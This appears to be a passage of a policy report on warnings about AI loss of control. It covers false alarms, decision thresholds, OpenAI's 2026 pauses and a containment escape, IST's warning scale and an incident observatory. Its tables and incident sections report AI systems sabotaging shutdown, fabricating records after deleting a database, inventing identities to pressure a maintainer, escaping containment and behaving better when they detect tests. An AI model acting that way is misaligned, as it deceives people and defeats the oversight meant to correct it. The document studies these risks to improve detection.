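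A gradual loss of control over AI has no date, place or perpetrator, which makes it harder to get warnings about it acted on. *The challenges experts face during creeping crises*, by Zaman, Rubin and Staupe-Delgado, compares how two international bodies dealt with slow dangers that lacked a single event to focus attention. On antibiotic resistance, the World Health Organization worked formally and from the top down, and produced strong evidence-based proposals but had less success in getting them onto the political agenda. The UN's climate body built a broad coalition from many fields and kept its subject on the agenda. The two dangers differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't prove that the coalition was the reason. Decades of attention to climate change have also brought much less action than scientists advised.

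A more direct response to Dahl's finding is to break the general danger into specific claims. "The benefits agency can no longer decide cases without its software, and its last experienced caseworkers retire in March" identifies an institution and a deadline and suggests an obvious remedy, whereas "People are losing control of AI" gives a minister no specific action to approve. Even with the specific warning, the minister might fix only that agency.

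### The cost of false alarms

Someone who acts on many weak warnings will usually be wrong. In May 1973, Israel's military command thought an Egyptian attack was more likely than it did that October, and the country carried out an expensive partial mobilization. No attack came. According to a note in Betts's article, the chief of staff, David Elazar, then lost credibility in his disputes with intelligence officers. He complained that he could no longer argue effectively against them, so he could not persuade his colleagues in October, when he was right. The note relies on a private communication from one scholar, Michael Handel. The May alert might also have helped to deter an attack, but Elazar could not have proved it.

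Tornado warnings are better evidence because there are thousands of them. About three-quarters of those in the United States are false alarms. In 2009 the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared tornadoes in places with different false alarm rates. Where the rate was one standard deviation higher, the expected number of deaths from a tornado was between 12% and 29% higher. This suggests that people who have heard many false alarms are slower to take shelter.

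In a study published in 2019, by contrast, JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto surveyed 4,162 residents of the southeastern states. People thought the warnings were more accurate than they were, and their county's actual false alarm rate did not predict whether they said they would take shelter. People may act differently when a siren sounds at night than they say they would in a survey, but the places Simmons and Sutter compared may also have differed in ways they couldn't measure. False alarms probably do some harm, though not enough to make people ignore warnings altogether.

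The harm could be greater with AI. Sheltering from a tornado takes a family less than an hour, while a company that pauses its research may fall months behind a competitor. The family also learns that evening whether the tornado came, but people may never find out whether a pause prevented anything.

### When a weak warning justifies action

A simple rule says when a precaution is worth its cost. If it costs *C* and would prevent a loss of *L*, and the danger has probability *p*, then acting pays on average when

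*p* × *L* > *C*, or *p* > *C* / *L*

A precaution that costs 1 and prevents a loss of 50 is worth taking when the chance of that loss is above 1/50, or 2%. Suppose officials receive 100 warnings, each with a 3% chance of being right, and act on all of them. They spend 100 and on average prevent three losses, worth 150, for a net gain of 50, even though about 97 of the warnings prove false. An official who correctly acted on the first 30 would have a 40% chance of having seen no real danger (0.97³⁰ ≈ 0.40), and would then probably find it hard to keep the job.

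Betts repeats a story about a man who supposedly worked in the British Foreign Office's research department from 1903 to 1950. Every year people came to him predicting war. "I denied it each time," he said. "I was only wrong twice." He was right in almost every year, but the two wars he missed killed tens of millions of people.

The threshold moves when the assumptions change:

- If the precaution works only half the time, it rises to 4%, and acting at 3% loses money.
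- If each false alarm also costs trust, acting at 3% stops being worthwhile once that extra cost exceeds about half the price of the precaution.
- If the official who decides pays the full cost of a precaution but would suffer only a fifth of the loss, the official's own threshold is 10%.

The last of these can explain why intelligent people who believe a warning still don't act on it. A minister may agree that there is a 3% chance of disaster and still reasonably expect to do better personally by waiting.

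Exact probabilities are unavailable for a gradual loss of control, but the rule can work with rough estimates. The two experts in the earlier example read the same evidence and put the danger at 71% and 2.5%. Both should support a precaution with a threshold of 2%. They would disagree only about more expensive ones, such as a precaution that cost 10 and so had a threshold of 20%. Keeping a few dozen caseworkers trained might well cost little enough for both to support, but banning AI from public administration would not. The rule becomes useless if someone treats the loss as practically infinite, because then any probability justifies any cost.

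### Britain's pandemic warnings

The British government had about ten years of warning before COVID-19. Ikani traces the warnings back to 2010, when the national risk assessment put a major public health disaster in its top tier. In 2016 officials rehearsed their response in two exercises, Alice and Cygnus, and reported that the country was not ready for a severe pandemic. Plans relied too heavily on the response to the 2009 flu outbreak, and people were already forgetting some of its lessons. The 2018 assessment again listed a pandemic among the greatest risks.

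Hardly anyone in government disputed the warning, but accepting it did not oblige any particular person to spend money by a set date. The Cygnus report had recommended better information sharing between public bodies, and in 2020 they still shared it badly. A parliamentary inquiry found that preparation was "constantly prone to being sacrificed" to short-term demands. A minister who postponed preparation in 2017 helped that year's budget and could expect to have left the post before anyone noticed.

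The warning was also partly wrong. The 2018 assessment rated the impact of pandemic flu five out of five and that of a newly identified disease only three. COVID-19 spread more easily from people without symptoms than flu does, and it had no existing antiviral. A government that had followed the advice completely would have prepared for the wrong disease. But faster data sharing and spare hospital capacity would have helped with either disease, which is a reason to favor precautions that don't depend on the forecast being exactly right.

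Once the virus arrived, ministers had to weigh a threat they didn't yet understand against the certain cost of closing much of the economy. Boris Johnson, then prime minister, later admitted that he "should have twigged" sooner how serious it was. The outbreak eventually forced the government to act, but a gradual loss of control over AI might never do so.

### Warnings and pauses at AI companies in 2026

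In 2026 many of the most prominent warnings about AI came from people who had built it. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter that month, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, although he judged current models low-risk. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) lists several senior people who had recently left OpenAI, including its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke.

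These are strategic warnings in Dahl's sense, since they describe a grave danger but not when or how it will arrive. Resignations are also ambiguous, because people leave jobs for many reasons. Someone who gives up a valuable job to speak out is probably sincere but could still be wrong. A 10% chance of extinction would justify extensive precautions under the decision rule, but that estimate alone isn't enough to decide which ones to take.

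OpenAI did act several times that year. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced the first of two pauses, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* describes the second. Both followed specific discoveries:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI learned | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | It could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the "Critical" level for hacking ability | Required monitoring whenever Astra used tools |
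| By 18 August | Its models had broken into Hugging Face, and Astra might be Critical | Paused one kind of training for two weeks on models meant for release, and put its largest planned run on hold |
| 20 September | A research model had gained limited internet access | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October |
| 28 September | A newer version, GPT-6.1 Astra, fell short of its safety standard | Delayed the release |

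The decision of 7 August came closest to following the rule that weak evidence can justify action. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company was acting before it had confirmed the danger, because it could not rule it out. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

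The August pause was the first time OpenAI had paused any development for safety reasons, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The company reported great cost and delay, so these measures were more than gestures. But they were partial and short, and GPT-6.1 Astra was on sale by mid-September. Specific incidents seem to have prompted them more than general warnings did, as Dahl would expect. Staff still had some influence. Beaumont's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own researchers had voiced the concerns that held back Astra. According to the company, the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which had to be balanced against unauthorized behavior.

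Anthropic concluded instead in August that its most capable models needed no pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Axios noted that both companies were preparing to go public. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety nonprofit, told Axios that the length and strength of such efforts would depend on market pressure and on how hard it was for companies to verify that their models behave as intended.

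Competition makes it harder for a company to act on a warning alone. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in September that he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rival companies. Governments have not set a common rule. Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The Next Web reported that the call promises shared alerts about serious incidents but sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Shared alerts would help companies warn each other, but the signatories did not agree on how to respond to a warning.

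### Actions prepared in advance

In her 1965 paper on Cuba and Pearl Harbor, Roberta Wohlstetter advised preparing a wider and finer range of responses, so that leaders could match their actions to how much they knew. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy could order more reconnaissance flights, and then a naval blockade, without having to choose at once between a protest and an air strike. The decision rule leads to the same advice. If a threat would cause a loss of 50, a response that itself causes a loss of 1 makes sense when the probability of the threat is above 2%, and a response that causes a loss of 10 makes sense only above 20%. Leaders who have prepared only the second response will do nothing when the probability is between 2% and 20%.

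A prearranged trigger goes further by committing a named person or body to a named action once a set condition is met. People agree on it while they are calm and don't yet know who will lose out. When the condition is met, nobody has to risk their reputation, as Elazar did, by calling for action.

OpenAI set a trigger of this kind in August. If its monitors detect that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. Those teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Doubt is therefore enough to cause a pause, which it was not at NASA before the Challenger launch.

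The September incident showed how such a rule can fail. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The company had already decided what should happen next, but the automatic shutdown failed. The model kept running for another two and a half hours, five times the limit in the August rule, before someone stopped it by hand.

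OpenAI has since described, in *Control Room*, a new system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also stops it if the system itself breaks down. The second feature matters more, because in September a broken shutdown mechanism left the model running. The 35-second limit doesn't address hesitation, because it starts only once a person or an automatic rule has decided to stop the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out the wider arrangements. EconoTimes reports that these include an automatic pause if a research model reaches the internet, which removes the hesitation in that one case.

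Betts's trade-off applies to triggers as well. A low threshold stops harmless work, and staff may look for ways around it, while a high one misses dangers. Choosing a threshold in advance lets people argue about this trade-off before they know which model or whose project the threshold will stop, though it doesn't remove the trade-off.

### Companies that rewrite their own thresholds

A trigger for action is of little use if the organization it binds can change it when the time comes to act. AI companies write their own safety frameworks, and the two leading companies have revised theirs as their models approached the limits.

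Anthropic's first framework, from 2023, required stricter safeguards for models above certain capability levels. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, note that it also committed the company to pausing development if it could not meet its requirements. In February 2026 the company replaced this structure with one that separates what it plans to do regardless of competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says that the company cannot commit to following those recommendations unilaterally. The company issued four versions of the policy between 2023 and 2025 and five between February and July 2026. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complains that requirements changed when they became inconvenient and the company has basically given up on hard commitments.

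OpenAI's policy was always looser. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends safeguards, which the company's leaders can reject, subject to oversight by a board committee. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post about the 2025 version, objected that OpenAI had not worked out what it would do about Critical capabilities. A model reached that level the following year. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the thresholds. A Critical rating had helped to bring about a pause in August, but by mid-November EconoTimes listed OpenAI's two newest products, both GPT-6.2 models, as Critical for cybersecurity. Their release broke no rule, because the framework had always allowed release with sufficient safeguards.

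The companies have a serious reply. Anthropic (2026) writes that its preset levels turned out to be "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't show that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high. A long laboratory trial that it supported also gave unclear results, and by the time such trials finish, more powerful models are available. Anyone who writes thresholds for a technology that doesn't exist yet will get some of them wrong, and it would be foolish to keep those forever. Anthropic also argues that if careful companies paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace of development.

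The frameworks have also had some effect. Anthropic says its policy pushed it to build filters against biological and chemical weapons, and other companies and lawmakers adopted similar ideas. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and to explain any material change within 30 days. In November OpenAI announced that four outside organizations would assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). EconoTimes reports that California sued OpenAI the same month over at least 80 escapes by its AI agents and asked a court to order safeguards.

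This reply defends changing thresholds well, but it is a weaker defense of letting a company decide alone when to change them. NASA's manager for the boosters also had technical reasons each time he waived his own launch constraint. A company could keep most of the flexibility if a revised threshold applied only to models it had not yet begun to train, and if an outside body had to approve any exception. These rules would not solve the problem of competitors. Anthropic has promised to follow some of its stricter recommendations if it can be confident that its rivals are doing the same, which could work if the others made matching promises and someone could verify that they were kept. OpenAI has proposed shared thresholds for the industry, but it left the exact threshold open, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary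 of the plan.

### A trigger for slow change

These thresholds and halt procedures are meant for active loss of control and for misuse. They depend on what a model can do or has done, so none would be triggered if officials at a benefits agency gradually stopped reading files. And no one could switch off that agency's software in 35 seconds without also stopping people's payments.

A trigger for passive loss of control would have to respond to what people can still do, and begin with steps cheap enough to take on weak evidence. For the benefits agency, a legislature might agree on something like this when it first approved the software:

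| Condition | Action | Who must act |
|---|---|---|
| Officials miss more than half of the planted errors in one audit | Halve the number of cases each official signs per day for three months | The head of the agency |
| They miss more than half again in the next audit | Decide one case in ten without seeing the software's recommendation | The agency, on the outside auditor's order |
| The agency cannot get through a week's cases without the software | Stop cutting staff and train new caseworkers | The finance ministry, from money set aside in advance |

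The numbers are illustrative. A later legislature could repeal the scheme, though not quietly, and the agency could not repeal it at all. The first step would take effect without anyone having to prove that the country was losing control of AI. If the software proved excellent, the agency would have made some decisions more slowly and employed a few caseworkers it didn't need.

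## Warning scales and incident tracking for AI

A prearranged trigger works only if people have decided what to watch for and can agree when they have seen it. Two think tanks have drawn on intelligence work to try to meet these conditions for AI. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), in the United States, published a list of indicators and a warning scale in February 2026. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, in Britain, counts incidents that users report online.

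### How analysts build an indicator list

According to Grabo, the items on a Cold War indicator list came from logic or long experience of war, from knowledge of a particular country's military doctrine, or from what that country did in its last war or crisis.

Grabo did not think analysts could get a warning by counting the items they had ticked on a list. They usually see only a fraction of the items even before a real attack, and many of the same items appear before a military exercise.

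Lists of warning signs also reflect the mistakes of the people who write them. In 1981 the KGB, the Soviet security service, began a program called RYaN to detect preparations for a Western nuclear attack. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, later published some of its instructions. In them, the KGB told officers to count lit windows and parked cars at government buildings, and to report any rise in the price paid to blood donors, although British donors are unpaid. Gordievsky recalled that officers who doubted that the West was planning an attack still sent alarming reports because Moscow had asked for them, and that Moscow then took the reports as confirmation.

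A list also misses whatever its compilers ruled out. An Israeli analyst in 1973 who was waiting for Egypt to acquire enough air power would still have been waiting when the attack began. People compiling a list for AI have no doctrine or past war to work from. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), the paper that sets out IST's scale, draws on published experiments, interviews, two simulated crises and four private discussions with AI companies, researchers and policy experts.

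### IST's seven indicators

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues define loss of control as a state in which an AI system has departed so far from its authorized limits that its operator can no longer prevent, contain or reverse unwanted results. Their indicators are behaviors that could signal movement toward that state:

| Indicator | Meaning | Example in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Secretly pursuing other goals while appearing to comply | Models took fewer covert actions when they recognized that they were being tested |
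| Manipulation | Exploiting vulnerable people or weak oversight | Models learned to target susceptible users, even when these were only 2% of all users |
| Deception | Systematically creating false beliefs | After deleting a company's database, a coding agent made over 4,000 fake user records |
| Self-preservation | Resisting shutdown, correction or replacement | OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials |
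| Unauthorized resource acquisition | Obtaining access, tools or other resources beyond what was allowed | None of the paper's documented cases has this label |
| Goal misgeneralization | Competently pursuing the wrong goal | A program trained to collect a coin at the right-hand end of a game ignored the coin when researchers moved it |
| Model and behavior drift | Gradually becoming less aligned through use and updates | ChatGPT's behavior changed over time |

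Including unauthorized resource acquisition before it had a labeled case counts in the list's favor. There was none in February, but by August IST had found the behavior in every incident it reviewed from that summer.

Other entries are weaker. Most of the evidence comes from experiments, some of which researchers designed to provoke the behavior. The paper also counts security flaws in about 12% of AI-written code files as goal misgeneralization, without saying how often human programmers make such mistakes. Drift, the indicator most concerned with gradual change, has some of the weakest support. The paper relies on a study from Stanford and Berkeley that compared the March and June 2023 versions of ChatGPT's models. That study showed that behavior changed between versions, but not that repeated use weakened a model's alignment.

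### Applying the levels to a British test

The paper's warning scale runs from 0 to 5. This is a shortened version:

| Level | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| 0: Baseline | No indications anywhere, including in research |
| 1: Low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2: Medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator |
| 3: High | A consistent pattern across deployments, two or more indicators in the same system, or signs that the behavior is becoming more frequent or sophisticated |
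| 4: Severe | Widespread incidents; three or more indicators in a single case; strategic concealment; measurable harm |
| 5: Emergency | Control mechanisms have fundamentally failed, corrections do not work, and harm is occurring at scale |

In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute tested AI agents' hacking abilities, giving them internet access and turning off the safeguards that normally prevent misuse. According to IST, the agents took 17 unauthorized actions, 15 by a Claude Mythos 5 agent and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused, and the UK institute found no evidence of harm.

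The institute replayed the scenario for an October report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. Newer Claude models attacked less, but their outputs also more often included statements that they were being tested, so recognizing the test may partly explain their better record.

IST put the July case at Level 2, together with the Hugging Face intrusion and the incidents that Anthropic found in its own records. It also found three indicators in the British case: unauthorized resource acquisition, deception and manipulation. A careful reader could use the published scale to defend any of four levels:

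| Level | Argument for placing the British case there |
|---|---|
| 1 | It happened during a test with safeguards turned off |
| 2 | The agents reached real systems, but in isolated incidents |
| 3 | A single system showed at least two indicators |
| 4 | A single case showed three indicators, and the invented identities look like strategic concealment |

Much of the disagreement arises because the paper separates the main conditions for Level 4 with semicolons and doesn't say whether one is enough or all are necessary. If all are necessary, the British case falls short of Level 4 because it caused no known harm. But two indicators in one system are enough for Level 3, so the case seems to belong at Level 3 or higher unless the reader dismisses it as only a test. IST justifies Level 2 by saying that the incidents had moved beyond the test environment and had one indicator in common. This fits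 the entry for Level 2 but doesn't explain why Level 3 doesn't apply.

In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Ritika Verma, one of the scale's three creators, says instead that the step from Level 3 to Level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse the situation. By that test the British case can't be Level 4, because one maintainer stopped it by saying no. Reversibility is a sensible criterion and closer to what people mean by control than a count of indicators, but it isn't among the conditions listed for Level 4.

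The 2025 case of the deleted database shows why the choice matters. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues associate it with deception, self-preservation and scheming, and it involved both concealment and harm. If meeting one condition is enough for "Severe", the world had reached that level before the scale existed, because of an accident from which the company recovered. If every condition must be met, officials might have to wait for widespread incidents and measurable harm before they could declare Level 4.

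*The Loss of Control Playbook*, the Apollo Research report by Stix and colleagues, would probably rank the British case near the bottom of its scale of severity and persistence. That scale is a better guide to the damage so far, but IST's approach is better suited to warning, because an agent that invents people to deceive a stranger is worrying even when the stranger isn't fooled.

A warning scale also needs a rule for lowering its level. In 2002 the United States introduced a color-coded terrorism alert with five levels. The national level never fell below yellow, the middle color, and the government replaced the system in 2011. IST's paper gives no rule for lowering a level, and Level 0 was already ruled out when the paper appeared because experiments had produced indications. The paper also doesn't attach an action to each level. In August, IST responded to Level 2 by asking policymakers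 and companies to pay attention, ask questions and seek clarity, but it didn't assign a specific step to a specific person.

Nobody has published a test of whether independent readers assign the same levels. IST could run one with little effort by giving several people the same 20 incident descriptions, having them mark each condition as met or not met, and publishing the disagreements. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience did something similar before it began counting.

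### Counting incidents from public posts

Most incident databases depend heavily on news reports, so they tend to miss technical failures that hurt nobody. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) describe another source, the screenshots and chat links that people post when an AI system does something alarming. Their method became the Loss of Control Observatory, which the UK AI Security Institute funds. It has four steps:

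1. Software searches X, formerly Twitter, for posts that mention AI, contain a word suggesting misbehavior or alarm, and include an image or a link to a chat. Between October 2025 and March 2026 it collected 3,391,950 posts.
2. A cheap AI model removes posts that are clearly irrelevant and keeps doubtful ones. This left 183,420, which the paper calls transcripts, although many turned out to contain no good evidence.
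3. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, scores the evidence in each remaining post from 0 to 9. It gave 895 posts a score of 5 or more.
4. Software and manual checks merge posts about the same event, leaving 698 incidents.

The last step matters because 112 of the 895 posts were about a single event, in which an agent deleted hundreds of a user's emails while ignoring orders to stop.

The paper defines scheming as the covert pursuit of goals that differ from those of a system's users or developers. The 698 incidents are "scheming-related", a broader category that includes disobedience without concealment. The highest score, an 8, went to an agent that published a blog post attacking a volunteer who had rejected its proposed change to a widely used programming library. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found no catastrophic incidents, and most of the harm was minor or easy to repair. They accept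 that some of the worst damage, such as deleted databases, may have come from misunderstood instructions.

They also measured agreement on the scores. Two experts rated 52 posts, and their agreement was 0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Claude's agreement with the experts' combined score was 0.77. This doesn't show that Claude was a better judge than either expert, because an average of two people's scores varies less than one person's. The researchers also chose Claude because it did best of nine models on those same posts.

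The 52 posts were a deliberate mix of good examples and irrelevant material, whereas fewer than 1 in 200 of the posts that Claude scored in the main study passed. If Claude wrongly accepted one in 400 of the posts without good evidence, about half of the 895 would be mistakes. The total also depends on the cutoff, since 516 of the 698 incidents scored exactly 5. A cutoff of 6 would have left 182.

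### Why the count rose

The paper's main result is a steep rise in incidents over five months. Each column covers 32 days:

| | 12 October to 12 November 2025 | 9 February to 12 March 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9 times |
| Posts discussing scheming that passed the first screening | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7 times |
| Posts with a negative reaction to AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3 times |

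The difference is far too large to be luck. More talk about scheming can't explain it alone, because the number of incidents grew nearly three times as fast as the number of posts. A constant error rate in the scoring can't explain it alone either, because if Claude had wrongly accepted the same share of posts throughout, the number of mistakes would have grown only 1.7-fold.

The comparison doesn't show that AI systems became more inclined to misbehave. Companies released several new agents during those months, and people gave agents more work. If agents did five times as many tasks in the last month as in the first, that would explain the whole rise without any change in the rate of misbehavior per task. Comparing incidents with posts about scheming doesn't rule this out, because those posts are a poor measure of how much people use agents. Users may also have learned to post better evidence,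 so that a complaint that would once have scored 4 now counts as an incident.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge these explanations and say they would need to know how many interactions took place without scheming. AI companies could supply much of this information by publishing the number of tasks their agents perform each month. For an emergency service, though, the total number of incidents matters even if the rate per task is flat, because five times as many incidents need five times as much attention.

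### The count since March 2026

The observatory's later figures do not continue the steep rise. It recorded 158 incidents in June and 306 in July, according to Sina's Chinese news report *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026). Newspapers emphasized the jump between those two months, and The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) described July as a record.

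July may have been the highest calendar month, but its rate of 9.9 incidents a day was almost the same as the 10 a day in the last 32 days the paper covered. June's rate was about half that. At the paper's estimated growth rate of about 47% a month, July would have had nearly 2,000 incidents. Unless the observatory changed its method, the count fell after March and then recovered. A reader who compared July only with June would see an emergency, even though July's rate was about the same as March's.

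The running total is less clear. Sina gives 1,664 incidents. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports more than 1,600 so far in 2026, but that total may go back to the start of monitoring in 2025. The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) puts that start in November, although the paper's data begin in October. A monthly table with a fixed definition would prevent such confusion.

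The trend is hard to confirm with other trackers because they count different things. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database added 148 entries from May to July, while the observatory counted 464 incidents in June and July alone. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a tool that uses AI to classify the same database's entries, so the tool has the same gaps as the database. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that logged the news story about the observatory's July figures as a separate incident, titled *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (OECD, 2026). Adding these sources together would count some evidence twice.

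All of them probably capture only a small part of what happens. Professional users often can't post their employers' records, and many people never report a problem. A newsletter post, *AI* (Parekh, 2026), quotes an Axios report from September that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behavior. Those episodes may not meet the observatory's definition, but they suggest that company records would be a much richer source than posts on X.

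### When the software obeys

Both designs are meant to detect AI systems that misbehave, which seriously limits their use for noticing passive loss of control. The software at the imaginary benefits agency does exactly what it is told, so IST's scale would register nothing, however many agencies worked the same way. The observatory would have nothing to count either, because officials who are content with the software have no reason to post screenshots of it.

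IST's paper distinguishes active from passive loss of control and includes a scenario in which people slowly hand their agency over to AI. In the institute's interview, Mariami Tkeshelashvili says the most dangerous scenario is losing control so gradually that nobody notices in time. Yet the paper defines an indicator as a behavior of an AI system, so a fall in the number of people able to decide a benefits case can't qualify, however large it is.

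Better-behaved software could make both measures misleading. If agents became 100 times less likely to disobey, and organizations responded by giving them ten times as much work, incidents would fall by 90% while people handed over far more decisions. A minister could then cite the lower figure as proof that AI was under control and argue for removing more human checks.

The observatory's count could also fall because people stop being surprised. The observatory searches posts for words of shock and alarm, and it relies on users to post about events they think are worth mentioning. If people get used to misbehaving agents, as Twitter users got used to unusual temperatures, a deleted file that prompts an angry post today may prompt none in three years.

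### Why use them anyway

These limits are a reason not to treat a lack of warnings as reassurance. But active loss of control is dangerous in its own right, and the evidence for it grew in 2026, so tools that detect it are worth having even though they can't detect every kind of loss of control. People have to notice that an agent has escaped before they can contain it. In December, Verma (2026) argued in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect loss of control had not kept pace with what AI systems can do.

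The observatory can find a public post within minutes and without a company's permission, while an official report can take days. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that independent reporting must extend beyond the most advanced systems to agents built on openly available models. No single company can see everything these agents do, but their users still complain online.

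IST's scale is useful in a different way, because outsiders can check how it is applied. Its conditions are public, so they can point out that a case with three indicators received Level 2, and IST can either defend the decision or rewrite the rule. They couldn't check a private judgment that "the risk is moderate" in this way. Testers can already use the list of indicators to decide what to look for, though the levels aren't yet precise enough to trigger action.

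The observatory could also use the incidents it already collects to study human oversight. Each post about an agent that deleted files involves someone who gave it the power to do so. Researchers could record which human checks were missing, then ask the same users six months later whether they had restored any. If most had given their agents more access since the incident, that would be evidence of weakening oversight, even if the agents had behaved perfectly since then.

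## Measuring slow change in who makes decisions

To see a passive loss of control, which counts of misbehaving AI systems miss, someone has to measure what people still decide and what they could decide if they had to. At the imaginary benefits agency, four measures would cover most of it:

- Delegation: the share of decisions that the software makes, including those that officials sign without checking.
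- Overruling: how often officials reject a recommendation, and how often they are right to.
- Endurance: how long the agency could keep paying claimants if the software stopped.
- Reversal: whether anyone has ever taken decisions back from the software and kept them.

Delegation is the easiest to count, but it can rise either because the software is good or because people have stopped checking it. The other three help distinguish between these cases.

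### Overruling the software and being right

Imagine that software at two agencies makes 1,000 recommendations each, and that 60 of them are wrong. Officials at both agencies overrule 50:

| | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations overruled | 45 | 3 |
| Correct recommendations overruled | 5 | 47 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 20 | 104 |

Officials at both agencies overrule the software in 5% of cases. At Agency A, they correct most of its errors. At Agency B, they do no better than someone picking files at random, and claimants would be better off with the software alone, which makes 60 mistakes. A regulator who collected only the overruling rate would think the two agencies were the same.

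Some organizations have recorded how often staff override software. In 2014, Polish job centers began using simple scoring software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the result but did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to research by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. The figure doesn't show whether the clerks were right to agree so often.

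*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that gave its staff a computer-generated risk score for each call. A technical glitch made some of the scores wrong. Staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores, even when overruling the software required a supervisor's approval, which showed that these particular workers were still using their own judgment. Deliberately planted errors would test for this in the same way.

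### Taking decisions back

People sometimes reverse a transfer of decisions to software. Poland abolished its scoring system in 2019, after the constitutional court ruled against the regulations behind it. The software had been in use for only about five years, so many clerks presumably remembered working without it.

The US Navy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in 2006, when satellite navigation seemed to have made it unnecessary. The Naval Academy brought the training back in 2015 because satellite signals can fail or be attacked. Instructors drew on teaching materials from the merchant marine, which had never stopped teaching the subject. Recovering the skill would have been harder if every maritime school had dropped it too.

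Neither case involves modern AI, and two examples are too few to show how often reversals succeed. A useful record would also include failed attempts, along with how long each reversal took, who supplied the missing skills and whether the change lasted.

### What researchers propose to measure

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 measures for companies that use AI to develop AI. They want to track the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight the work needs and how much people achieve. They distinguish both amounts from oversight capacity, the ability to oversee. A company may have skilled reviewers and still skip reviews to save time or money.

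Their proposals come close to some of the four measures:

| Measure | Closest proposals | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation | Ask staff what part AI played in each high-stakes decision | Answers are subjective, and staff may play down AI's role |
| Overruling | Record defects in AI-generated work, how people reviewed it and when they found each defect | Reviewers may miss defects or disagree about what counts as one |
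| Overruling | Order an AI system to sabotage research in a test, and count how often the company's checks catch it | A system under orders may behave differently from one that misbehaves unprompted |
| Endurance | Track the number and seniority of human researchers | Numbers change for many other reasons |

None of the 14 directly tests whether a company could carry on without AI or records whether it has ever taken work back from AI. Headcount is particularly slow to reflect change. Chan and colleagues point out that human work may become more valuable just before full automation, so a company might keep hiring researchers until shortly before it stops needing them.

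To track a whole economy, Kulveit and colleagues suggest using labor's share of national income, which statistical offices already measure. In the US, this share has been stable for over a century, which provides an unusually long baseline. In their scenario of relative disempowerment, it would fall toward zero while the economy boomed. But the fall would probably be a late warning. An official who signs hundreds of decisions a day without reading them still draws a salary, so people could lose influence well before they lost their wages.

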